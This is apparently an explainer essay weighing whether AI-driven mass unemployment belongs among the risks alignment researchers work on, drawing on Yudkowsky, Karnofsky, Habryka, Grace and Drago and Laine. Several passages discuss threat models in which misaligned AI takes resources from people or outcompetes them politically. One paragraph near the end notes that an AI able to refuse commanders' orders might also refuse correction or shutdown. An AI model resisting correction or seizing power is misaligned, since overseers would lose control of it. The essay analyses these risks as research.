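Many of these things also happen in an ordinary recession, but then output falls along with employment. If automation were responsible, the economy would probably keep growing while a shrinking share of people had jobs. The clearest measure would be the share of prime-working-age Americans with a job, which was 80.7% in November 2026. If it fell by several percentage points over a year or two while output kept rising quickly, that would be hard to explain without automation.

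A single bad month would mean very little. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) saw mounting evidence in late September that the US labour market's recovery had regained momentum, but employers cut 6,000 jobs in November.

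## Why some alignment researchers set job loss aside

Few alignment researchers who set job loss aside think it is trivial. *Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?*, an answer for newcomers to AI safety, calls it "a real concern" but not a life-and-death risk for humanity. These researchers mostly argue that AI would probably do something much worse before it put most people out of work, that people could live without wages, that less work could be a good thing, or that they can do more good by working on alignment.

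### Whether dangerous AI would come first

In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, Yudkowsky considered whether AI would eventually cause mass unemployment and guessed "a moderately strong 'No'". He agreed with Hanson that wages could collapse if AI slowly passed the equivalent of IQ 70, 80 and 90 and took over more jobs along the way, but he didn't expect progress to be slow. He thought that only an AI with broad, general abilities could do most jobs, and that such an AI could probably also improve itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, so it might soon be far more capable than any person. Firms take much longer than that to adopt a new technology, so he expected the intelligence explosion to be over before moderately capable AI had pushed most people out of work.

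Yudkowsky thought that wages would hardly matter once superintelligence existed, because it would either care about people and make sure they lived well, or kill them and use their atoms for something else. He compared asking how superintelligence would affect the labour market to asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect US-China trade.

The evidence so far supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, while US unemployment remains low. Spending on AI has even created some jobs. Rainey reports that it helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026. AI is changing work at AI companies well before it changes most other work, as the argument requires. However, people who simply expect AI to spread slowly would predict the same thing.

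Yudkowsky's account of how AI would improve has held up less well. He didn't expect human programmers to gradually improve broad AI through the range of human ability, because he thought self-improvement would take over first. But they have been doing roughly that for several years, and companies have sold each new generation of models to employers. AI developers also have to train each new model on huge numbers of chips, which causes a delay that an AI rewriting its own source code wouldn't face. Even so, the period in which AI can do many jobs without being far beyond human ability could be short, since METR's time horizons are currently growing about tenfold each year.

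Mass unemployment could also happen before AI can do most jobs, if unemployed people took much longer to find work. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this. He thought AI might add to unemployment if something else, such as bad monetary policy, was already keeping displaced workers from finding new jobs. He didn't expect to see it within 15 years, or by 2028.

The adoption delay may be shrinking too. According to HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025), Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that companies were investing $500 billion in data centres to sell employers $2,000-a-month subscriptions, not to sell people $20-a-month ones. If he is right, AI companies have a strong reason to get their systems into workplaces quickly.

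Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, he argues that it is hard to make anyone unemployable. If AI could drive every truck, more than 3 million Americans would have to find other work. But to keep them out of work for good, AI would have to outperform them at essentially every task that anyone would pay for. They could still look after people who want human company, do intricate work with their hands, interview their neighbours for surveys or work on small, picturesque farms. Some of these jobs might pay well, because automation elsewhere would have made the country richer.

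AI that could automate science, which Karnofsky calls PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), might not have to match people at certain kinds of physical work or social interaction. He therefore sees a solid chance that PASTA would arrive before AI that could make low-skilled workers unemployable, and that it could transform the economy, or even lead to human extinction, while those workers still had jobs. He thinks people who expect the opposite order may be assuming that the same things are difficult for AI as for humans.

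AI has advanced much faster in software and office work than in care, cleaning or repairs, which fits this argument well. But Karnofsky uses a very strict standard for unemployment. An accountant who can still do some useful task may be out of work for years if the available jobs require retraining or pay less than unemployment benefits. AI that could do a scientist's desk work could presumably do much of the accountant's work too, and most American workers are in cognitive occupations. Karnofsky sets temporary displacement aside because economies constantly destroy and create jobs. That is reasonable at the usual pace, but less so if employers replace people much faster than before.

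Mass unemployment and AI capable of threatening humanity could therefore arrive within a few years of each other, in either order. This makes job loss an unreliable warning of existential risk, though it doesn't justify ignoring job loss. A government that waited for unemployment to rise before taking dangerous AI seriously might act too late. Campaigners who hope that displaced workers will force governments to halt AI development face the same problem.

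### Whether people could live on what they own

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, thinks unemployment is the wrong way to describe the danger. If an android cost a penny and did everything a person can do ten times better, nobody would hire a person at a wage that would buy enough food. But Habryka points out that someone who owned land could have an android farm it, or farm it themselves. If AI made most other things cheap, scarce resources such as land would buy more than before. As long as everyone respected property rights, humanity as a whole could live without wages.

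Habryka worries that superhuman AI wouldn't respect those rights. Many people would refuse to sell things that AI systems wanted, and an AI with a large enough strategic advantage would find it easier to take those things than to buy them. It could also carry out big projects more easily if it didn't have to keep the Earth habitable. Habryka compares this to a war that two countries might have avoided if they could have traded instead, which nobody would call an unemployment problem.

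The obvious reply is that most people own very little. One participant in the discussion said that the poorest 55% of the world's population owned about 1% of capital, the poorest 88% about 15%, and the poorest 99% about 54%. These figures match Credit Suisse's estimates for 2020, which Conversable Economist (2021) summarises:

| Wealth per adult | Share of adults | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
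| Under $10,000 | 55% | About 1% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 33% | 14% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 11% | 39% |
| Over $1 million | 1% | 46% |

The distribution was almost the same in 2022, according to Visual Capitalist. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* found that the share of adults with less than $10,000 had fallen to just over 41% by 2025, partly because a weaker dollar raised the dollar value of wealth outside the United States. The participant's 55% is therefore out of date, but ownership is still very unequal. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the poorer half of the world's population owns 2% of global wealth and the richest tenth owns three-quarters.

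These figures measure all household wealth after debts, including homes, so they don't show how much land or productive capital people have. A home saves its owner rent but doesn't pay for food. In the United States, UBS puts average wealth at $696,277 per adult, but the median at only $68,998. A 5% return on the median amount would provide about $3,450 a year, and even a 20% return would provide only about $13,800. The bottom half of US households hold 1.1% of shares and mutual funds, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), so they would gain little directly from a stock market boom.

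Secure property would therefore protect humanity from starvation, but most individuals could still fall into poverty. This is compatible with Habryka's claim that worthless labour would not by itself be an existential risk, which would require nearly everyone to die or lose power. He left open whether worthless labour would be a catastrophe.

It is harder to say whether property would stay secure once nobody needed human workers. Governments rely on citizens to serve as police officers and soldiers. If AI did that work, a landowner's rights would depend on whether the AI systems enforcing the law were aligned. Another participant was more hopeful, arguing that if people could make AI respect property, they could probably also make it obey laws against killing and laws that provide public assistance. Either way, people would need to solve the alignment problem first, which supports Habryka's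 priorities.

People might also lose their property without anyone taking it by force. If an AI system invests someone's money better than they can, they have a good reason to let it manage a little more each year, and the system has little reason to give up control. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) argues more broadly that AI agents with their own goals could outcompete people as workers, investors, persuaders and political strategists. She finds it implausible that people would be unemployable but still do well at politics. She compares asking whether someone worries more about unemployment or extinction to asking whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

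Grace accepts that AI could take all the jobs and leave everyone safe if it cared about people, and that an extremely capable AI could exterminate humanity before many people had lost their jobs. Her argument is a strong reply to Habryka if AI systems pursue their own goals within the law for a long time. It applies less well if they reliably do what their owners want, because the owners would then keep their wealth and influence, and the people at risk would be those who owned nothing.

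### Whether less work would be a loss

Many people in the alignment community expect automation to give people more wealth and free time, provided that AI doesn't kill them. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes the case for leisure in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026). He argues that 40% unemployment involves the same amount of work as a three-day week, though the first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful. If 100 people work five days a week, they do 500 days of work. If AI reduces that to 300, 60 people could work five days while 40 have no job, or all 100 could work three days. Tabarrok concludes that the difference between catastrophe and "wonderland" depends on distribution.

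History also supports Tabarrok's view. Since 1870, the average American's working year has fallen by about 40%, from nearly 3,000 hours to about 1,800, without a corresponding rise in unemployment. Childhoods and retirements have also grown longer, so work now takes up about 10% of a lifetime, down from 30%. Tabarrok suggests governments could continue the trend by declaring an "AI dividend" and adding public holidays.

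Working fewer hours lowers people's income unless their hourly pay rises. Someone who earns $200 a day makes $1,000 in a five-day week and $600 in a three-day week, so their daily pay would have to rise to about $333 for them to earn as much as before. Hourly pay rose so much after 1870 that people could work less and still live better. But if AI reduced the demand for labour enough to cut hours by 40%, it might also hold pay down.

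The earlier fall in hours was also slow, averaging about a third of a percent a year. For the same reduction to happen in ten years, hours would have to fall by about 5% a year. And people can share work only if they can do one another's jobs. If AI took over most accounting but little nursing, nurses couldn't give two days of their week to unemployed accountants.

Employers may not want to share the work either. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes companies that use the time AI saves to get more done. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, said AI had cut an eight-hour job to two hours, and that he could now get 20 hours' worth of work. This suggests that workers at those companies may not get a shorter week, but also that the companies haven't run out of work for people to do.

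The philosopher Michael Huemer goes further than Tabarrok in *In Praise of Job Destruction*. He doubts that AI will ever replace all human jobs, but thinks it would be wonderful if it did. He reasons that if there were no demand for labour, no human work would add to production. AI would have satisfied every desire that labour used to satisfy, and nobody would need to charge for the results.

If an android can replace a person's labour for almost nothing, that labour is nearly worthless, even if people still want many more things than they have. Anything that depends on land or energy could remain scarce and expensive. Huemer expects the value of an hour of labour to approach infinity as machines get close to doing everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, wages can collapse well before machines can do everything.

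Huemer considers whether a few people might own all the robots and share nothing. He answers that everyone else could carry on as they do now. For example, farm workers who lost their jobs to robots could pick fruit by hand and trade it for clothes made by former textile workers. He adds that robot farms can replace human ones only if people can afford their products.

Both answers have gaps. Farm workers rarely own the orchard, and its owner may prefer to use robots or sell the land for a data centre. Robot owners could also do without poor customers if they traded with one another, for example by exchanging energy for computer chips. Huemer's answer works best for people who already have the land and tools they need, so unequal ownership is still a problem.

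Most people get their share of what the economy produces mainly through a job. Abilities are spread much more evenly than wealth, so someone born without property can still learn a trade and earn a living. If labour lost its value, that person would depend on public payments or the generosity of owners. The World Inequality Lab finds that taxes and transfers already reduce income gaps by more than 30% in Europe, North America and Oceania. Less work could therefore benefit most people, but only if governments replaced the lost income.

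### Where an extra researcher would do the most good

Someone can accept all these objections and still choose to work on alignment. The usual argument is that unemployment already gets plenty of attention, while far fewer people work on making advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. Governments collect employment figures every month, central banks watch them, and economists have studied automation for two centuries.

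Suppose that two problems are equally easy to make progress on, and that doubling the number of people working on a problem always brings the same amount of progress. The good that one more person does is then roughly proportional to:

importance of the problem ÷ number of people already working on it

If, hypothetically, 20,000 people worked on job loss and 1,000 on alignment, job loss would have to be 20 times as important for a newcomer to do as much good working on it. Researchers who see alignment as a matter of human survival usually also think it is the more important problem, and some add that people have to survive before unemployment can concern them.

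Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in 2013, when he complained that economists would publish fewer papers on how quickly an AI could improve itself than on the migration of squirrels, even though the fate of humanity might depend on the answer. He urged young economists to study that question instead of the economy after advanced AI, because such an economy might never exist. Alignment has since attracted many more researchers, so the argument from neglect is weaker now, although the field is probably still small compared with labour economics.

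Skills are another reason to set job loss aside. A researcher who has spent years learning to detect hidden goals in neural networks would be a beginner at designing unemployment insurance. Comparative advantage implies that this researcher should usually stay in alignment and leave insurance to economists. But some alignment work is useful for both problems. For example, METR's measurements help researchers estimate how soon AI might escape human control and how soon it might take over a week's worth of an employee's work.

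The argument from neglect also depends on which question about jobs we ask. Many economists study how AI affects employment now, but far fewer seem to have modelled wages and ownership in an economy with AGI, where assumptions about AI's abilities matter most. An economist who understands AI, or an alignment researcher who advises one, could therefore do unusually valuable work on that question.

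Finally, solving alignment would not settle who benefits. Some researchers expect an aligned superintelligence to look after everyone, because that would be one of its goals and it could do so easily. This assumes it would be aligned with the interests of humanity as a whole. An AI system aligned with its owner's interests would provide for people without jobs only if the owner wanted it to or the law required it.

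## Why others count job loss among the risks of advanced AI

Governments and employers have practical reasons to treat ordinary people fairly well, even when they don't care about them, because they need people to do the work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Many researchers who count job loss among the risks of advanced AI worry about what would happen if that need disappeared. In their view, a job gives people influence as well as an income, and a basic income would replace only the income.

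*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that mass unemployment could leave people dependent on the owners of AI systems and with little reason to learn skills. Two works from 2025 developed this warning into a detailed argument.

### How being needed gives people influence

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after people both because people bring in money and because people can threaten their hold on power. Schools illustrate the first reason. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30% and spends $50,000 educating a child, who then earns $500,000 more over a lifetime. The government gets back $150,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $100,000, the government gets back only $30,000, and one that cared only about its budget would close the school. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would still want human teachers,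 but doubt that anyone with enough money to fund the schools would have a reason to do so.

The second reason is that AI could reduce the bargaining power people get from being able to refuse. Technology companies gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because an unhappy engineer could leave for a competitor. A government that ignores its citizens risks losing an election, facing strikes, and having soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. AI that could replace engineers, officials and soldiers would weaken these threats.

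Drago and Laine call the result the intelligence curse. It would develop roughly as follows:

1. AI does most work more cheaply than people, so employers stop hiring them.
2. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI, rather than on taxes from wages.
3. Spending on people no longer pays for itself, and people can do little damage by withholding their labour.
4. States and companies that spend less on people gain an advantage over those that spend more, so even well-meaning ones come under pressure to cut back.

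Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They expect AI to replace people as workers, decision-makers and producers of culture, with each loss making the others worse. A state that doesn't depend on its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them. AI could also give the state more influence over what citizens believe, making it harder for them to organise.

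People could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and a ministry that lets AI assess benefit claims may each be making a sensible decision, but after enough such decisions, people might be unable to change course. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent and could even lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources.

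Drago and Laine use military history to support the claim that rulers share more with people they need. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons could equip only a small elite, who fought from chariots and dominated the battlefield. Ironworking later allowed states to arm large infantry forces, and power became less centralised and wealth less unequal. The example makes the claim plausible, but it compares periods that differed in many other ways, and several rich democracies have relied on small professional armies for decades without taking the vote away from everyone else.

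### Evidence from oil states

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil. Countries rich in resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine think incentives are a central cause, because a ruler who gets money from natural resources doesn't need a productive population to tax.

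Supporters of the argument sometimes overstate this evidence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's public health record. Drago and Laine quote figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades.

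| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what each ruler had to do to stay in power. A ruler who faces a credible threat of revolt may spend money on public services to win support, while one who doesn't can keep the money. Omanis therefore got better healthcare even though their government didn't need their taxes.

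Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI. A government could use AI to identify opponents early and autonomous drones to defeat an uprising. Even a ruler who had bought off the public could later return to repression.

Norway is a more hopeful example. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has built up a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Countries that have strong institutions before AI displaces most workers may therefore have the best chance of sharing the gains. Drago and Laine think few countries could follow this path, because few are as well governed as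 Norway.

Every oil state still needs some people. Even Equatorial Guinea's president needs human guards, and most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages. In a state with AGI, people could have less influence than the citizens of any oil state do now. But many leading AI companies are in the United States, which was a democracy long before they existed.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, while oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia. A large shift from taxes on wages to taxes on AI companies would make governments less dependent on workers. We couldn't tell from that shift alone how governments would treat workers, since Norway gets about the same share of its revenue from oil as the Democratic Republic of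 the Congo gets from mining, and the two countries treat their people very differently.

### Influence without work

Pensioners are a problem for the theory. Most don't work, so they can't strike, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Politicians still protect their pensions because pensioners vote. If votes are enough, people who lose their jobs to AI could also keep their influence, especially if they became a majority.

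One reply is that democracy depends on people being needed. A government that cancelled an election today would need officials and police officers to enforce the decision, and millions of other people to keep working. Pensioners benefit from this dependence even though they no longer work. If AI did all those jobs, a government could cancel an election with far less cooperation from people.

However, the government would still have to want to cancel the election, and courts, parties and customs would have to fail to stop it. The pensioner example suggests that automating the army, the police and the civil service could damage democracy more than unemployment in offices and factories would.

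A falling labour share is also weaker evidence of lost influence than it appears. lydianottingham notes that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on the scenario from Korinek and Suh in which machines learn to do every task and the labour share collapses. But the labour share can fall while wages rise. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 and the labour share falls from 60% to 10%, so workers' total income rises from 60 to 100. With a 30% tax on all income, the government collects 30 from wages instead of 18, and educating people may still be a good investment. But wages now provide only a tenth of its revenue instead of three-fifths, so it has much less to lose from a strike.

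Another objection, in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that these scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes things worse, but not feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, new political movements or limits on how companies use AI. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

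People would probably resist being displaced by AI, but workers can stop production only while employers still need them. A dockworkers' strike is powerful when machines can do a third of the work, but it achieves little when machines can do all of it. If people saw the danger early, they could use their influence while they still had it. But they might not act in time if AI displaced them gradually and most of them remained comfortable.

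### If AI does what its owners want

Alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of harm. An AI system that faithfully follows instructions will help a company replace its staff or a dictator find dissidents. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls the remaining problem "Phase 2". After people solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse in Phase 1, they still have to work out how to keep control of a world in which AI does nearly everything better than they do.

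In an interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin raised the objection that humanity wouldn't lose income if people owned all the AI systems, because people would also receive all the profits. Like Habryka's argument about property, this is more reassuring for humanity as a whole than for someone who owns nothing.

Duvenaud also worries about competition between owners, even if every AI system is aligned. For example, the owners of two shipping companies might both want to approve every large contract. If one owner lets an AI system sign contracts within seconds, the other has to do the same or lose customers. Both owners still receive their profits and both AI systems do as they are told, but neither owner makes many decisions any more.

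The two owners could agree to keep approving contracts themselves, and their AI systems might help them negotiate. In a discussion of the LessWrong version of Zvi's essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote that the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and gave the example of an arms race between neighbouring states that all have AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make irreversible threats while a state with less sophisticated diplomats refuses a complicated deal for fear of eventually losing power. Drago and Laine hope that AI will improve coordination, but they expect it to replace workers first.

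*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could turn out very well, and refusing could be a grave mistake. It also suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge. Its author guesses that such scenarios are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

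Job loss still matters even if that guess is right, because it could contribute to extreme concentration of power, which is much of what Drago and Laine fear. In their worst scenarios short of extinction, a few AI owners have almost unlimited power. Even their best default outcome troubles them. Everyone would live well, as in a much richer Norway, but people without capital could no longer rise through talent or hard work, because anyone with money could buy AI better than the best human founder or scientist.

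How bad this would be depends partly on values. One participant in a LessWrong discussion considered permanent rule by the owners of AI only slightly better than everyone dying. Another thought technological unemployment could cause a global catastrophe, but not an existential one, because at least some people would still control powerful AI and could build a great future with it.

### Whether unemployment and extinction have the same cause

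Grace summarizes the argument that AI agents with their own goals could cause human extinction. According to this argument, people will build AI that does everything better than they can, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. The more capable agents will then gain resources and influence, leaving people with less of both. An AI that deliberately killed everyone would be an extreme example of this loss.

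She thinks that if people lost only their jobs, there would be an "excruciating upheaval", but probably not extinction. She finds unemployment so alarming because an AI that could outcompete people at work could also outcompete them in politics, so they would probably lose their other sources of influence at the same time.

This is plausible as a claim about ability. AI that could replace lawyers, lobbyists and advertisers could presumably run a better election campaign than any human team. But politics has formal barriers that most jobs don't, since replacing voters with AI would require changing the law. AI agents would at first have to work through people, by advising ministers or persuading the public. This would give people some protection, though less if they came to rely on advice they couldn't check.

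A LessWrong user went further than Grace and defended technological unemployment as the main concern about AI. The user argued that if people remained competitive at most tasks, even AI systems that cared nothing for them would rather trade with them or enslave them than kill them. People who produce something valuable can survive without relying on anyone's goodwill or respect for property, but they would lose that protection if their work became worthless.

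This may explain why AI systems might tolerate people, but slavery is not a reassuring alternative. People can also be safe without having economic value. Children and many disabled people produce little that anyone could sell, and most societies protect them because other people care about them. AI that reliably cared about people could protect everyone in the same way, so even someone who accepts the argument has a reason to work on alignment.

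### Unrest and weaker governments

Job loss could also make it harder to deal with other dangers from AI. *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk*, an essay by a software developer who used to work in finance, argues that mass unemployment would cause political instability, weaken the institutions that would have to respond to a dangerous AI system, and reduce funding for alignment research, all when stability and funding were needed most.

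The author puts the chance of AI causing lasting unemployment of 20% or more within 20 years at 30% to 50%. The author considers this about ten times as likely as a major AI catastrophe that kills hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and such a catastrophe about ten times as likely as extinction. These personal estimates imply a 0.3% to 0.5% chance of extinction, which many alignment researchers would put far higher.

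The essay also argues that mass unemployment would kill many people directly. It cites Harvey Brenner's finding that each additional percentage point of US unemployment led to at least 40,000 more deaths a year. On this basis, it argues that a 50% chance of 50 million deaths deserves at least as much attention as a 0.5% chance of 5 billion, since both amount to 25 million expected deaths.

Brenner's findings are disputed. The economist Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that US death rates tended to fall when unemployment rose, partly because fewer people died on the roads. Many people would also reject the comparison because extinction would prevent all future lives as well as ending present ones.

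The claim about political instability doesn't depend on those numbers, and it has some historical support. The Nazi party's share of the German vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, when more than five million people were out of work. In the United States, the Great Depression instead led to the New Deal and Social Security. Mass unemployment can destroy a democracy or push it into major reforms, and it is hard to predict which.

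The claim about funding is weaker. In an ordinary depression, output falls, so governments have less to spend. If automation caused the unemployment, output would probably be growing, and governments could afford more safety research as long as they taxed the profits. But a government that relied on those profits might be reluctant to slow AI development, even if the technology had become dangerous.

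Unrest could also begin before AI has replaced many workers. Workers who expect to lose their jobs in five years might strike or vote for radical parties now. Jedlička compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect transformative AI to arrive soon.

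In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk, so the attack is poor evidence that job loss causes unrest. But many people on social media applauded the attack, which the article attributes to widespread frustration with billionaires and AI companies.

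### Job worries as a source of support for AI safety

Some campaigners see concern about jobs as an opportunity to build support for AI safety, the wider effort to prevent AI from causing serious harm. AI safety has little popular support of its own. Transformer reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, while job loss ranked relatively high.

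Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it forms alliances with larger groups of voters. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks these issues and existential risk arise because a few unaccountable executives and investors are gaining enormous power. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about existential risk but thinks campaigners have to "take side roads" to get there.

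The policy researcher Anton Leicht opposes this strategy. He fears it would turn AI safety into an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's complaints about AI and eventually gets laws passed that leave out existential risk. He also worries that a badly run popular movement would damage the field's reputation for expertise.

Both sides have a point, because some policies would help with both job loss and the other dangers of AI, while others wouldn't. A general slowdown in AI development would give workers time to adjust and researchers time to improve alignment. A law requiring shops to keep human cashiers would protect some jobs but do nothing about an AI system that could help someone build a biological weapon. US unemployment is also still low, and campaigners who told people to expect mass unemployment soon might find it harder to persuade them of anything else if it didn't arrive.

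### What researchers would do differently

In *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the harm it does to people's agency and dignity at work. They want governments to support displaced workers and include more people in making AI policy, so that large companies don't write the rules for themselves. They also call for open training data, royalties for people whose work AI companies use for training, and better ways to detect and label AI-generated content.

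They cite research by Demirci and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's release, online freelance job postings for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to those for manual-intensive work. This is a warning for freelancers, but permanent employees may be less exposed because they are much harder to replace.

Several of the proposals also have little to do with mass unemployment. Royalties would pay illustrators for pictures that AI companies had used, but wouldn't bring in new commissions. A label on an AI translation wouldn't make a human translator cheaper. These policies may be worthwhile for other reasons, but they would do little to preserve the bargaining power that Drago and Laine think people get from being needed.

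Hazra and colleagues also criticise AI researchers for moving from building systems that assist people to building systems that replace them. Drago and Laine similarly want developers to prioritise AI that makes people more productive, and later to align AI systems with individual users so that ordinary people have capable AI of their own. They also favour investing in defences against AI-enabled attacks, because fear of such attacks gives governments a reason to centralise control of AI.

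AI that assists workers is hard to keep separate from AI that replaces them. In a 2023 experiment that Hazra and colleagues cite, programmers worked 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. At Anthropic, a tool that once helped people write code now writes most of it, though the company still employs engineers. A developer that deliberately limited its AI to assisting workers could also lose customers to one that didn't.

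Much of the work on job loss may not suit alignment researchers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to gradual loss of human control in which AI spreads widely, people lose their jobs and they can no longer afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed through how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

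Alignment researchers could still contribute to some of it. Duvenaud mentions plans for an index that would track how much influence people are losing. He also describes training language models only on text from before a date such as 1950 and testing how well they predict what happened next. If they did well, researchers could use similar models to compare the likely effects of different policies.

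Another question is whom AI systems should obey when they take over jobs in which people can now refuse orders. Drago and Laine point out that an army of AI systems could act without the consent of large numbers of soldiers. Alignment researchers could study whether such systems should refuse to carry out a coup, and how to make that refusal reliable. But an AI system that can refuse its commanders' orders might also refuse to let them correct it or shut it down.

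## How opinion has shifted since 2013

Many economists have become more worried about AI and jobs, while the heads of the leading AI companies have alternated between warning and reassurance. The clearest change among alignment researchers is that more of them now write about the subject, which is weaker evidence of a shift in opinion than a record of people changing their minds.

### Alignment researchers

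In 2013, Yudkowsky guessed that AI would not cause mass unemployment, partly in response to people who blamed automation for the slow recovery from the financial crisis. Karnofsky held a similar view in 2022. Warnings became more common after that. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* covered mass unemployment in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues published a long argument in 2025, as did Drago and Laine, and Grace followed in 2026.

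Most of these later works have different authors from the earlier ones, so they don't show a general change of opinion. The field has also grown a great deal since 2013, so it produces more essays on every subject. It is hard to find a well-known alignment researcher who once set job loss aside and has publicly changed their mind.

The nearest case is Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems. In 2019 he went to an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2, an early language model, to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) still thinks GPT-2 was harmless, but only because it was too incompetent to do damage. He now believes the people who worried about its successors were right, and he wrote the essay to persuade his younger self.

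Carlini argues that AI could replace workers without being better than them. Banks make callers work through long automated menus because the menus are cheap and at least some callers find an answer or give up. Carlini expects employers to accept AI workers for the same reasons, and once a model has learned a job, a company can run a million copies of it. In March 2025 he put the chance of US unemployment rising above 10% within five years at 10% or more if governments and society did nothing to prevent it.

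Carlini thinks job loss is more likely than human extinction and would come first, so he wants campaigners to start there. He accepts that this advice would fail if AI went from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks. In 2019 he doubted that language models posed any serious risk, so he isn't a convert from Yudkowsky's position. He changed his mind because the models improved, not because of a new argument about unemployment. He wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.

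Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, told a Vatican conference in May 2026 that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026). In July, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on its safety, signed an open letter about AI and the economy. Neither said how job loss ranks against other dangers, so both could still think that alignment researchers should leave it to economists.

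### The three camps in April 2026

The Carnegie paper sorts the best-known views on AI and work into three camps. Only some of the people in them are economists.

| | Alarmed | Patient | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effect | AI replaces much white-collar labour within about a decade | AI changes work gradually over several decades | AI creates more work than it removes |
| When AI will do many work tasks reliably | Within 5 to 10 years | In more than 10 years | Views vary |
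| Strength of job creation | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Examples | Anton Korinek, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman | Daron Acemoglu, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson, Marc Andreessen |

Tawil traces their disagreement to two disputes, one about how fast AI will improve and how much will hinder firms from adopting it, and the other about how strongly and quickly AI will create new work. Someone in the excited camp can therefore agree with the alarmed camp about what AI will be able to do and still expect plenty of jobs.

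Evidence on the first dispute has changed quickly. In support of the patient camp, Tawil cited the Remote Labor Index, on which the best score in March 2026 was only 4.17%. By November it was 41.3%. The increase undermines the claim that AI can't do long, complicated tasks, but it is weak evidence of how soon a hospital or a law firm will reorganise around AI.

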